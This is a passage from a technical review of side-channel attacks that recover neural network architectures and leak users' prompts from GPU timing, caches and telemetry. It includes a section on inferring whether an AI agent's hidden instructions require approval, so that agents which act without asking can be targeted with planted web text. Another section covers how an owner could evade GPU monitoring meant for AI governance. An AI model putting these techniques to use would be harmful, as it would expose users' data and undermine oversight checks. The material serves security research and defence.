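Dutta and colleagues described this test as preliminary. They gave averages without saying how much individual runs varied, and they didn't train a classifier. Between 256 and 512 neurons, each additional neuron added about six misses, so a layer of 300 would cause less than 3% more misses than a layer of 256. The spy could tell the two sizes apart only if repeated runs of the same network varied by less than that. The paper's 99.91% accuracy is for recognising six sample programs, such as vector addition and matrix multiplication, none of which was a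 neural network.

The traces also showed how many times the program went through its training data. With two passes, the same pattern of misses appeared twice.

### Timing the link itself

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) timed NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other, instead of the cache. Training a network on several GPUs uses these links heavily. In data-parallel training, each GPU has a copy of the network and processes part of the batch, and the GPUs combine their results before the next step. Each time, they have to exchange at least one number per weight.

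A rough calculation shows why this can identify a network. GoogLeNet has about 6 million weights, or 24 MB at four bytes each. VGG-16 has about 138 million, or 552 MB. Over one link at 20 GB per second, the speed of each link in the DGX-1, the transfers would take about 1.2 and 27.6 milliseconds. A spy that can tell when the link is busy could easily distinguish the two. But the total doesn't reveal how a network divides its weights among layers.

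The spy sent 256 bytes at a time over the link and timed each copy. Even a 4-byte transfer by another program could delay the copy by more than 10%. The researchers recorded 50 traces for each of 18 programs, and used a fifth of them for testing. Ten of the programs trained neural networks, from a simple regression model to ResNet-50, and eight simulated molecules. The paper's headline F1 score of 97.78% also relies on NVLink's performance counters, but the researchers reported results for timing alone. These are the best F1 scores in each set-up:

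| Victim's GPUs | Timing only | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|
| DGX-1, two P100s | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| DGX-1, four P100s | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| DGX-1, eight P100s | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| Google Cloud, two V100s | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Google Cloud, four V100s | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Google Cloud, eight V100s | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time, so a clock alone gave the spy most of the information that a clock and counters gave together. Counters added 7 to 10 points on the DGX-1 and 12 points with eight GPUs in the cloud. With two or four GPUs in the cloud, they made almost no difference. Each test set had only 180 traces, so one trace changes the score by about half a point.

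The spy monitored a single link, which may explain why its accuracy in the cloud fell as the victim used more GPUs and spread its traffic over more links. Zhang and colleagues described this decline as general, but timing on the DGX-1 worked best with four GPUs.

They did not report a separate score for the neural networks, and some of the mistakes may have been among the molecular simulations. They also left layer sizes for future work. The result is therefore closed-set identification, like the profile-based attacks, and the list included few closely related entries apart from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

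The timing attack also requires both programs to run on the same machine or in the same virtual machine. When the spy and the victim had separate virtual machines, the spy could not send its own data over the victim's link, so it had nothing to time. For that case, the researchers returned to performance counters and used them to identify animated characters, not neural networks.

### How an empty loop measures another program

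The three attacks so far used a probe that read memory or sent data. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead presented a spy that times an empty loop on a single GPU thread. When the victim gets the GPU partway through the loop, the loop takes longer, and the extra time reveals how long the victim ran.

The attack exploits time-slicing, the default on NVIDIA GPUs. The GPU switches to the next program when the current one reaches its maximum turn length or runs out of work.

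NVIDIA has not fully documented the length of these turns, so the researchers measured it. They timed loops of different lengths, first alone and then alongside a program that repeated a 1.8-millisecond matrix multiplication. Loops of up to 2.0 milliseconds took the same time in both cases. From 2.1 milliseconds, the loop took about 2 milliseconds longer when the other program was running, because the GPU interrupted it to run the matrix multiplication, with about 0.2 milliseconds of overhead. The GPU interrupted longer loops two, three or four times, which is consistent with turns that last about 2 milliseconds at most.

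The researchers chose a loop of 2.5 milliseconds for the attack because the GPU interrupts it exactly once. If the victim's turn lasts v milliseconds, the spy measures a total time of

t = 2.5 + v + 0.2,

so v = t − 2.7. A reading of 3.2 milliseconds means that the victim ran for about 0.5 milliseconds. The longest normal reading is about 4.8, when the victim uses its full turn. If one of the victim's kernels needs more than a full turn, the GPU splits it, and the spy may measure either part.

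The spy needs a clock that keeps running while the victim is using the GPU. On some recent cards the GPU's own clock stops during this time, but CUDA can record timestamps before and after a kernel, and the time between them includes the interruption. Any CUDA program can use these timestamps, which have a resolution of half a microsecond.

The spy repeats the loop to obtain a series of the victim's turn lengths. Training produces a pattern in this series that repeats with every batch. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern was longer. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-13 produced extra readings between 3.0 and 4.0 milliseconds, which correspond to turns of 0.3 to 1.3 milliseconds. ResNets mostly produced readings of 4.5 to 5.0 milliseconds, so they used nearly all of each turn.

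The loop uses little of the GPU's hardware, as Kim and colleagues emphasise, but nothing else can run during the spy's turn. If the victim ran only in the turns that the spy measured, it would have the GPU for at most 2.1 of every 4.8 milliseconds, or 44% of the time. A user might well notice that training had become much slower. The researchers did not report how much the attack slowed the victim.

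### Twenty networks on three graphics cards

The victims were 20 image classifiers from PyTorch's example program for training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Eight belonged to the VGG family, eight were ResNets or ResNet variants, and four were versions of ShuffleNet V2, a design for devices with limited computing power. The researchers ran the attack on three consumer graphics cards with NVIDIA's security patches installed.

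They first recorded 100 passes through 4,000 images for each network and trained an LSTM on the series of readings. (The paper gives a total of 20,000 recordings, but 100 for each of 20 networks would be 2,000.) They then tested it on 50 new passes per network, once with the same images and once with images that it had not encountered in training:

| Graphics card | F1 score, same images | F1 score, different images |
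|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| RTX 3080 | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| RTX 4090 | 95.8% | 94.4% |

The six scores average 94.40%. Changing the images lowered the score by less than one point on average, which fits the earlier explanation that a dense network does the same work whatever values pass through it. An attacker can therefore collect training data without access to the victim's private data.

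The researchers' "model recovery" is again closed-set identification and does not recover any layer sizes. The attacker also needs to run every candidate on a similar card, because the researchers tuned the loop and collected data separately for each card.

Still, the 20 networks are reasonably hard to tell apart, because many are closely related. Some pairs differ only in whether they use batch normalisation, and the ShuffleNets differ in the number of filters but not in the number of layers. The spy could distinguish most of the networks without measuring memory traffic.

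### When other programs take turns too

On a busy GPU, the spy's loop may also include turns that belong to neither the spy nor the victim. To test this, the researchers ran one, two or three copies of a small benchmark program in the background on the RTX 4090. They trained a classifier under each condition and tested it under all three:

| Background programs when collecting training data | One during the attack | Two during the attack | Three during the attack |
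|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87.0% | 75.4% | 50.2% |
| Two | 69.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| Three | 61.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |

The average F1 score was 85.87% when the number of background programs was the same in training and in the attack, and 67.67% when it differed. The average for the whole table is 73.74%. The worst score, 50.16%, came from a classifier trained with one background program and tested with three.

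Background activity therefore harms the classifier's performance less than a change in that activity does. With three programs running in both phases, the classifier did slightly better than with one. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring tool to check how many programs are running and choose a classifier to match. This would work for a steady load, but the load on a shared server can change during the attack.

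The background programs were also identical and probably light. The researchers discarded readings above 5.3 milliseconds as outliers, but only about 0.08% were that high. When the victim uses a full turn, that limit leaves about half a millisecond for everything else. A second training job in the background could add up to two milliseconds to each reading, and its turns would vary as much as the victim's. The table also has no row for an attacker who trained on a quiet machine, where data is easiest to collect.

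### What could stop the empty loop

Restricting the counters has no effect on this attack because the spy doesn't read them. Wei's team had also spied on a victim between its turns on the GPU, but Kim and colleagues note that the team had to install an older driver to regain access to the counters. Dividing the cache between programs would not help either, since the loop barely uses the cache.

NVIDIA could stop ordinary users from reading the timestamps or make them less precise, but many legitimate programs use them to measure their own performance. The researchers expect that attackers would eventually find another clock, because the victim's turns on the GPU would still vary in length.

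Changing the turns would address the cause. If every turn lasted exactly 2.1 milliseconds, whether or not the program had enough work to fill it, every reading would be 4.8 and the spy would learn nothing. But a program with half a millisecond of work would leave the GPU idle for the other 1.6 milliseconds. The GPU could instead vary the maximum turn length unpredictably, so that the spy couldn't choose a loop that the GPU would interrupt exactly once. NVIDIA's software for car computers already supports three maximums, depending on a program's priority.

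Existing detectors would not catch the spy, because they look for programs that cause unusual numbers of cache misses or similar events, and its empty loop causes hardly any. A provider could instead look for a program that keeps launching the same short kernel and never uses the result, but an attacker could disguise this by adding some real work.

The researchers did not test any of these defences, but they found that MPS removes the signal when both programs use CUDA, because the programs then no longer take turns. MPS would still be a poor defence, because it brings back the contention that the main 2018 attack relied on.

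NVIDIA acknowledged the finding but told the researchers that such leaks are hard to remove entirely without significantly reducing performance. It recommended that users with sensitive work keep untrusted programs off their GPU or confine them to a separate partition.

It is uncertain how far the attack extends beyond these 20 classifiers. The researchers tested it only during training, when repetition helps the spy, as it did in Wei's attack. A deployed network may classify an image within a few milliseconds, which is enough time for only one or two readings.

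The researchers did not test data-centre GPUs or large language models. The method should work in principle on any GPU where programs take turns, and they expect it to extend to AMD and Intel cards. But turn lengths are informative only if they vary. A large model whose next kernel is always waiting would use every turn in full, and the spy would get the same reading each time. The ResNets came close to this on consumer cards. Smaller models, or training that often waits for data from the CPU, would probably leak more.

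### Timing a processor one instruction at a time

Timing can reveal far more to an attacker who also controls the operating system. *DNN Latency Sequencing*, which Park, Kong and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes such an attack on networks that run on an Intel CPU inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system can't read. Although the attack doesn't target GPUs, it shows how exactly an attacker who controls the timing can recover an architecture.

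The operating system can't read the enclave, but it can interrupt the program running inside. The attackers set a timer to stop the program after roughly every instruction and recorded how long each instruction took. A single time reveals little because most instructions take about equally long, but a series of times is characteristic of a particular function. The attackers trained a neural network to label functions from these series, and the order of the functions revealed the layer types.

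The researchers found the sizes by counting loop iterations. In Darknet, one of the three libraries they tested, the loop that adds a constant to each output of a fully connected layer runs once per output, so the number of iterations equals the layer's width.

They trained the method on 300 random networks for each library and tested it on 100 others. It found the right number of layers every time. These are the shares of hyperparameters that it recovered correctly:

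| Detail | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of a fully connected layer | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Filter width | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Number of filters | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Size of a max-pooling window | 71% | 58% | 72% |

On average, the method recovered 97.3% of a network's architectural details with Darknet, 96.4% with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% with ONNX Runtime. The pooling window was the hardest detail to determine, as it had been from memory traffic. Most other sizes affect several functions, so an error from one function can be corrected using another, but only one function in Darknet depends on the pooling window.

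Unlike the GPU classifiers, this method doesn't need the victim's network to be on a predefined list, but it does require detailed knowledge of the software. Park and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the library, its version and the size of the input images, had a copy of the program to study, and could run the victim's network repeatedly. They averaged 50 recordings of each victim, reserved a processor core for it and fixed the processor's clock speed. The test networks followed the same construction rules as the training networks, but the method also recovered most details of two published designs that didn't follow those rules.

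None of the GPU attacks in this section could stop the victim after each instruction. The spies had to infer what happened during whole kernels or turns, and GPU libraries pad their work to fill tiles, which hides exact layer widths. The accuracy of the CPU attack therefore doesn't indicate what a spy could recover from a GPU.

Instruction-by-instruction timing could still matter indirectly to networks that run on GPUs. According to Wang and Oswald, most designs for protected computing on GPUs keep the GPU's driver in a protected area of the CPU, called an enclave. An attacker who could follow the driver's code might learn which kernels it launches, but Park and colleagues did not test this. Intel's AEX-Notify feature disrupts such timing, though most software for building enclaves did not yet support it when Park and colleagues wrote.

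### Signals outside the machine

Physical measurements need neither counters nor a program on the victim's machine. The current in a GPU's power cable varies with the GPU's workload, and a nearby probe can record the resulting changes in the magnetic field around the cable. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs tend to emit stronger signals than CPUs because they use more power and move more data, and that an attacker doesn't always need to know how the chip works internally. No driver setting can block these measurements, but someone has to bring equipment close to the machine.

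## 2025–2026: What counters and telemetry show about large language models

Most of the attacks so far targeted image classifiers on a single GPU. InferNet's list included language models, but Anwar and colleagues profiled each network on one all-zero input at a time. Companies that serve language models to the public process many users' requests together, usually with software optimized for speed and often on several GPUs, which changes what an observer can measure.

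### How serving a language model changes the signal

Large language models are transformers, which stack many copies of the same block. In each block, an attention step combines information from different tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward step then processes each token with large matrix multiplications. The repeated blocks expose structure in an activity trace. Kernel counts give the number of blocks, as they did for RoBERTa, and a width measured in one block applies to all. A standard transformer has only a few unknowns, such as the number of blocks, their width, the feed-forward width and the number of attention heads, whereas each layer of AlexNet could differ. Averaging over the identical blocks also reduces noise. An attacker who can measure only timing benefits less, because identical blocks produce few distinctive readings.

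A language model also works in two phases. It first processes all the prompt tokens together, then generates the answer one token at a time, using stored results from earlier tokens. In the earlier example of a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, the number of rows m would be 512 for a 512-token prompt but 1 for each new token of the answer. Generating the answer therefore takes about one operation per byte of weights, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read memory.

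The time a model takes to generate each token exposes its size. A model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each has to read 14 GB for every new token, which takes about 7 milliseconds at 2,000 GB per second, roughly the memory speed of an A100. An observer who can time the steps can reverse this calculation, although inefficient software would make the model look larger than it is. A 500-token answer also repeats the step 500 times, and this kind of repetition helped Wei's team spy on training.

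Batching hides information about individual users more than it hides the model's architecture. A server combines requests so that it reads the weights once per step for all of them. If 40 users are waiting for their next token, the matrix dimension m is 40 instead of 1. The value of m changes as requests arrive and finish, but the layer widths and the number of blocks stay the same. The library may choose different kernels for different values of m, though, so a profile recorded with one request might not match a busy server. An attacker who relies on known profiles would have to record each model at many batch sizes.

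Fused kernels hide some boundaries between layers, as TVM's did for image classifiers, but they can also make the sequence more regular. Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySniff*, profiled vLLM, a program for serving language models, and found that it launched the same sequence of 216 kernels in all 360 token-generation steps they recorded. Such a constant sequence reveals nothing about the text, but it is well suited to recognising the model and its software.

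Spreading a model over several GPUs hides part of it from an observer on one card. If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of every feed-forward matrix, a layer with 11,008 outputs looks like one with 1,376. If four GPUs each hold eight of the model's 32 blocks, the observer counts only eight. An administrator who can measure every card can add up the layer widths or block counts.

The GPUs also have to exchange results, which creates a new signal. When they split each matrix, they typically combine one set of numbers per token after each attention or feed-forward step, and the size of that set equals the model's width. A width of 4,096 at two bytes per number produces 8,192 bytes per token. An attacker who could measure traffic on the link and knew the batch size could therefore calculate the width. This example is theoretical, and neither of the two main attacks on language models described below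 tested a batch of several users' requests or a model spread over several GPUs.

### Which experts process a prompt

An ordinary (dense) language model uses all its blocks' weights for every token, so the amount of work hardly depends on the text's content. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design. In each block, a small network called a router selects a few sub-networks, or experts, for each token. This saves computation, but the selection depends on the text, so GPU measurements do too.

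In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this dependence to recover users' text, not the architecture. They mainly attacked DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 26 layers with 64 experts each and uses six experts per layer for each token. They ran the model on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and, for a separate attack, on an AMD processor. The model's software ran the selected experts one after another, so the researchers could measure each one separately.

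In the prompt phase, the attacker measures how many tokens each expert received. Each expert calls its activation function once, and the number of threads in that kernel is proportional to the number of tokens. Ding and colleagues read the thread counts through NVIDIA's Nsight tool and found a correlation of 0.993 with the true token counts. They call the thread count a performance counter, but an activity trace also records it, so restricting access to the hardware counters alone might not stop the attack.

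While the model generates its answer, the attacker learns which experts each new token used through the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of the GPU's recently used memory address translations. The spy reads a 4 GB buffer to clear the TLB, waits for the victim to generate a token, and then times a read from each expert's memory. A fast read means that the victim recently used that expert. Neighbouring experts share TLB entries, so the spy sometimes wrongly included an expert that lay between active ones. It correctly identified 94.3% of the active experts.

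The paper's figures for this second channel imply a TLB with 64 entries, since it covers 2 GB at 32 MB per entry. Processing one token through six experts in each of 26 layers, with two entries per expert, would need up to 312. A single check after each token would therefore find traces of only the last few layers. To observe the earlier layers, a spy would probably have to measure while the victim was still working on the token.

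Ding and colleagues assume an attacker with considerable access, who shares the machine and the loaded model with the victim and can study the model in advance. They write that Nsight does not require root privileges, which is true for users who trace their own programs. But this attacker needs records of another program's kernels, which normally requires permission to measure the entire device. An attacker who can time reads of the model's weights also already has the model, including its architecture.

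To test how much the experts reveal, the researchers first recorded the token counts directly in the model's code. They used artificial medical prompts and trained a classifier to name the illness from 116 possibilities:

| Prompts | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts) | Qwen1.5-MoE (60 experts) | TinyMixtral (4 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, about 50 tokens | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Free text, about 150 tokens | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |
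| Known template, about 50 tokens | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Known template, about 150 tokens | 97.9% | 96.0% | 53.8% |
| Template not used in training | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |

Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. The two models with many small experts leaked far more than TinyMixtral, whose experts are less specialised. Ding and colleagues explain that short prompts leak more because the private details make up a larger share of the text. That explanation fits most of their results for templates. With free text, however, the two larger models leaked the illness more often in long prompts, perhaps because a longer description mentions more symptoms.

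The researchers also reconstructed DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answers from direct recordings of which experts the model used for each token. They recovered between 91.5% and 93.6% of the tokens in three collections of text. When they trained the attack on one collection and tested it on another, the share fell to between 67.8% and 86.3%. Even a few wrong tokens can change the facts in an answer. One reconstruction dated an event to 1989 instead of 1999, and another gave the wrong Latin name for the house mouse.

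When the attack used GPU side channels instead of direct recordings, it identified the illness in 99.8% of short prompts with a known template and recovered 82.5% of the answer tokens. The paper's abstract reports 92.8% for answers, but that figure comes from the attack on the CPU. Measuring thread counts slowed the victim by 7.9%, and the TLB method slowed it by 5.0%, which a user might not notice.

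When three other programs ran the same model on the GPU, the share of experts that the TLB method identified correctly fell from 94.3% to 68.3%. The thread counts remained reliable because Nsight labels each kernel with the context it belongs to.

Batching would probably weaken the attack more, because the requests then share the same kernels. Suppose each token uses six of the 64 experts in a layer, and the router spreads tokens evenly and independently. The chance that an expert is idle during a step with b tokens is then (58/64)ᵇ, so eight tokens use about 35 experts on average, and 32 tokens use about 61. With 32 tokens, almost every read is fast, and the TLB reveals little about anyone's text. The thread counts would still show how many tokens each expert received, but only as a total across all users.

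The same token counts could reveal part of the architecture to someone who did not know it. Each token goes to a fixed number of experts, so if the counts in one layer add up to 300 for a 50-token prompt, the router must choose six experts per token. Counting the different experts that appear over many prompts would give the total number of experts in the layer. Ding and colleagues had no reason to test this, since their attacker already knew the model.

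Dense models can leak text too, in parts of the calculation where memory addresses depend on the input. In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) monitored a cache that the CPU and GPU share on Apple's M1 chip. In tests on the small models TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, they recovered prompt keywords with up to 94.8% accuracy and answers with up to 88.9%. One possible source of the leak is the table where a language model looks up each token, because the row it reads depends on the token.

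The amount of work a model does can also depend on the input. Hadad (2026) found in *Shape and Substance* that some image-processing models cut square pictures into more pieces than oblong ones. Square pictures took about 2.3 times as long to process, so timing revealed a picture's shape. Like MoEcho, both attacks reveal what a user submitted to a model, not how the model is built.

### One instruction in a hidden prompt

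Fu and colleagues tried to find out whether an AI agent had been told to ask the user before any consequential action or to act without asking. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages or deleting files. An attacker who plants misleading text on web pages would prefer to target agents that do not ask.

The victim was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, running on a single A100. The spy used the timing loop from TIMESLICE-SANDWICH to measure how long the victim was busy with each request, without reading any counters or telemetry.

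The two instructions had the same number of tokens, and the model had processed them before the measurement began, so the spy timed only the task that followed, which was the same in both cases. The instruction still affected the timing because attention combines each token of the task with the stored results for the instruction. This changes which experts the router chooses, and so how many different experts run. In the first experiment, all 24 tasks took longer with the instruction that activated more experts.

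The attacker first runs the same model on the same task with each of the two instructions and records the average times, then measures the victim and picks the instruction whose average is closer. In the main test of 120 scenarios, this was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Fu and colleagues fixed the method before collecting the data and made their predictions before seeing the answers, so they could not have adjusted the attack to fit the results. Accuracy was still 88.8% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under either instruction.

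These results depend on favourable conditions. The attacker knew the model, both instructions, every task and the order of the requests. The victim handled one request at a time, and no third program used the GPU. Each measurement also combined two requests with the same instruction, which reduced the noise.

The attack was also easy to notice because it raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the spy measured less often, the response time was 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. A spy on another GPU, or in a separate partition of the same one, detected no activity.

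The victim's software ran each selected expert separately, whereas vLLM launched a fixed sequence of kernels. This suggests that a typical server would leak less, but Fu and colleagues profiled vLLM only while it was generating tokens, whereas their attack measured the prompt phase. They also tested a simple defence, in which a separate program applied the approval rule after the model had proposed an action. With this defence, the model received the same prompt under both settings, and the classifier did no better than chance.

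### No reconstruction of a production-scale model

None of these studies recovered the architecture of a production-scale language model from performance counters. Ding's main victim model has 16.4 billion weights and Fu's has about 30 billion, far more than the image classifiers in the earlier attacks. But both attackers had the model from the start, and Fu's attacker read no counters.

According to Fu and colleagues, two other papers from 2026 come closer to the question. *Behind Bars* identifies which language model is running in another partition of a GPU. *GhostAccess* identifies the architecture and size of another cloud customer's model through the CPU's cache. As Fu and colleagues describe the two methods, neither relies on the GPU's own counters.

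The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that large models are safe. An administrator with a full trace could use the repeated blocks and thousands of nearly identical steps to reconstruct a dense transformer's architecture, probably more easily than that of an irregular image classifier. An attacker limited to a neighbouring program gets much less information, particularly if the model fills several GPUs that nobody else can use.

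### Measuring a GPU on purpose

The same signals could help an inspector check how someone is using powerful GPUs, for example under an agreement that limits AI training. The owner controls the machine and could falsify its counters, so *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests measurements that do not rely on the owner's honesty. With the owner's knowledge, the inspector sends the GPU a task and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer arrives later because of the same contention that side-channel attacks exploit.

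The researchers tested four kinds of task on a T4 and an H100, a more recent data-centre GPU:

| Task | What the GPU has to do | What a delay indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one gives a rare result | Other work is using the cores and memory |
| Delay function | Square a large number many times in sequence | Other work is using the ordinary arithmetic cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Other work is using the tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication |
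| Memory check | Process data that the inspector stored on the GPU earlier | The data is no longer in GPU memory |

Larger language models delayed the hash and matrix puzzles more than smaller ones. But the time to solve a puzzle depends partly on luck and follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. An average over 100 puzzles is therefore uncertain by 10%, so an inspector could easily miss a 10% slowdown. Averaging over 400 puzzles reduces the uncertainty to 5%. The delay function needs fewer repetitions because it always takes nearly the same time on an idle GPU.

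The memory check gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues stored 60 GB of random data on the H100 and requested an answer at unpredictable times, at most two minutes apart. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead of the GPU's. Running the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory and caused a visible delay. An owner could not hide this by moving the data back when a request arrived, because copying 60 GB takes about 0.9 seconds even at 64 GB per second, roughly the top speed of the link between the two memories.

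The check uses little power and hardly slows legitimate work, but it occupies most of the GPU's memory. The other three tasks run continuously, so they use more power and compete with the owner's programs.

The researchers showed that the timings differed, but they did not measure how often an inspector would raise a false alarm or miss a violation, and they left the choice of thresholds to future work. An inspector would need those error rates before accusing anyone, since a slow answer can have an innocent cause, such as a busy network.

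An owner with two identical GPUs could evade all four tests by answering them on one and training on the other. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the type of GPU from small rounding differences in its arithmetic, but they accept that these are the same for every card of the same model. The large gap in the memory check also helps the owner, because 350 milliseconds is ample time to forward a request to another machine in the same building.

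The memory check could miss small models even without a second GPU. On an H100 with 80 GB, the inspector's data leaves 20 GB free, and a model with 7 billion two-byte weights needs only 14 GB. A correct and prompt answer therefore does not show that the GPU is idle.

The tests measure how heavily a program uses certain parts of the GPU. This can distinguish a large model from a small one but does not reveal the number or size of a model's layers. Monfared and colleagues intend this limit because they think monitoring should not expose a developer's architecture, but they acknowledge that the response times could reveal coarse patterns in the owner's other work. If an inspector sent short tasks often enough, they would collect much the same series of timings as a spy would.

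## What an architecture discloses without the weights

Identifying one of the 90 networks on Anwar and colleagues' list gives an observer at most log₂ 90, or about 6.5, bits of information. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model, at 16 bits each, occupy 112 billion bits, about 17 billion times as many.

The 6.5 bits are an upper limit, reached only if every network on the list is equally likely. If half of all developers used the same network and the rest chose evenly among the other 89, identifying the network would reveal about 4.2 bits on average. Reconstructing an unlisted architecture yields more information, but still very little compared with the weights. A standard transformer takes 32 bits: nine each for the width and the feed-forward width, as calculated earlier, and seven each for the number of blocks and the number of attention heads, if neither exceeds 128.

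In the 2018 experiments, two cooperating programs passed about 4,000 bits a second through the free-memory reading. Sending 112 billion bits of weights at that speed would take 324 days, and an ordinary victim isn't trying to send them. Counters also reveal almost nothing about weight values, because a dense network does the same work whatever its weights are.

### Why bits are a poor measure of value

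The value of leaked information depends on how much work it saves the attacker. A four-digit PIN contains only about 13 bits, but it is more useful to a thief than a gigabyte of the owner's holiday photographs.

If an attacker can query the victim, identifying its network from a list of 90 saves at most a factor of 90 in work, because the attacker could instead prepare an attack for each network and see which one works. Reconstructing an architecture can save far more. The CPU attack in *Cache Telepathy* reduced the possible architectures of a VGG network from more than 10³⁵ to 16, a gain of about 112 bits. An attacker could feasibly train all 16 to find the right one, which would be impossible with 10³⁵.

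An observer who learns the model's name can also download its weights, all 112 billion bits, if the developer has published them.

### What a competitor could calculate

A language model's dimensions largely determine what it costs to run. Suppose a competitor learns that a model has 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 11,008, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 2 7B. Each block has four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 × 11,008. Together, the blocks and the input and output tables for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens contain 6.74 billion weights, which take up 13.5 GB at two bytes each.

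The server also has to store two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every block, so that later tokens can refer to earlier ones. In this model they take 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes per token. Some designers reduce this by letting several attention heads share the same keys and values. On an 80 GB GPU that reads 2,000 GB per second, the difference is large:

| | Each of 32 heads has its own | Groups of four heads share |
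|---|---|---|
| Keys and values per token | 524,288 bytes | 131,072 bytes |
| Conversations of 4,000 tokens that fit | 31 | 126 |
| Data read to give each conversation one more token | 78.5 GB | 79.5 GB |
| Tokens generated per second, at most | 790 | 3,170 |

The last row assumes that memory speed is the only limit, and the right-hand column ignores a small saving in weights. Even so, sharing cuts the cost per token by roughly three quarters. Someone with an activity trace could probably detect the sharing. Serving software often computes the queries (a third set of numbers used in attention), keys and values in a single multiplication, which would have 12,288 outputs in the first design and 6,144 in the second. With tiles 128 columns wide, the launch record would show 96 columns of tiles for the first design and 48 for the second.

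Developers usually find good dimensions by training many networks and comparing them. A competitor who reads these dimensions from a trace can skip those experiments, but still has to collect data and pay for the training. The architecture doesn't reveal the training data, the learning rate or how long training lasted. For example, Llama 2 7B and its chat version have identical layers but respond to users quite differently.

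### A better substitute for the victim

Hu's team measured how much knowing an image classifier's architecture helps an attacker fool it. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but the network mislabels it. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

An attacker who can't see inside the victim builds substitutes for it. He alters the image until the substitutes give the label he wants, then submits it to the victim and hopes for the same mistake. In the preprint behind DeepSniffer, Hu and colleagues used four substitutes at a time, on the theory that an image that fools four networks is more likely to fool a fifth. The victim was ResNet18, and the test images came from ten classes of ImageNet, with 100 images per class:

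| Substitutes | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and a DenseNet | 14.6% |
| Four VGG networks | 18.1% |
| Four DenseNets | 25.5% |
| Four larger ResNets | 43.0% |
| Four networks built from the extracted architecture | 75.9% |

For the last row, the researchers trained four networks whose layers and connections they had inferred from memory traffic and whose dimensions they had guessed.

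The preprint's main comparison is between the first three rows, at 14.6% to 25.5%, and the last. The fourth row is just as informative, because it shows what an attacker gains from the family name alone. Knowing the family raised the success rate by at least 17 points, and the closer reconstruction added another 33. Some of those 33 points may have come from depth, because the larger ResNets had between 34 and 152 layers, while the reconstructed networks were about as deep as the victim. Hu and colleagues also didn't report a test with ResNet18 itself as a substitute, which would have shown how much a perfect reconstruction could achieve.

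With 1,000 images, random variation in which images were chosen would typically change these figures by less than 3 points. Testing only one victim leaves more uncertainty. In a separate test on one pair of classes, the researchers drew random sets of four substitutes from their collection. The average success rate was 17%, the best was 34%, and every set above 20% included a ResNet.

Hu and colleagues reported the same main figures in the peer-reviewed version of 2020. The 2022 test by Patwari and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size because the victim's own network was among the substitutes. Both experiments used convolutional image classifiers, so they are poor evidence of how much knowing the architecture would help an attacker against a language model.

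Researchers also disagree about how closely the substitute has to match the victim. According to *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an attacker can use any pre-trained network from the right family that performs about as well. Hu's figures suggest that this would be enough for many attacks but would make a targeted attack considerably less likely to succeed.

### Attacks that begin with an architecture

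*Cache Telepathy* reviews three kinds of attack on a network's privacy and finds that all of them assume the attacker knows the architecture. In model extraction, the attacker sends the victim many inputs and trains a network with the same architecture on the answers. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the victim's training data. He trains several networks with the victim's architecture on data he controls, learns how their outputs differ between records they were trained on and records they weren't, and looks for the same difference in the victim's outputs. In the third attack, he extracts the model first and then works out which loss function its developer used in training.

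Some of these attacks do not require knowing the victim's architecture, although that was the position in 2018. An attacker who only wants a network that behaves similarly can train one of a different design on the victim's answers. Finding the victim's design through queries, however, takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier search that took 40 days of GPU time for a simple seven-layer network, even though the searchers already knew the number and types of layers.

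Attackers who want the weights depend much more on knowing the architecture, because they must know which multiplication the chip is performing at each moment. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) held an electromagnetic probe near the GPU of a Jetson. They guessed values for a weight, calculated how many bits would change in the chip when it multiplied each guess by a known input, and identified the correct value as the one whose predictions best matched millions of recordings.

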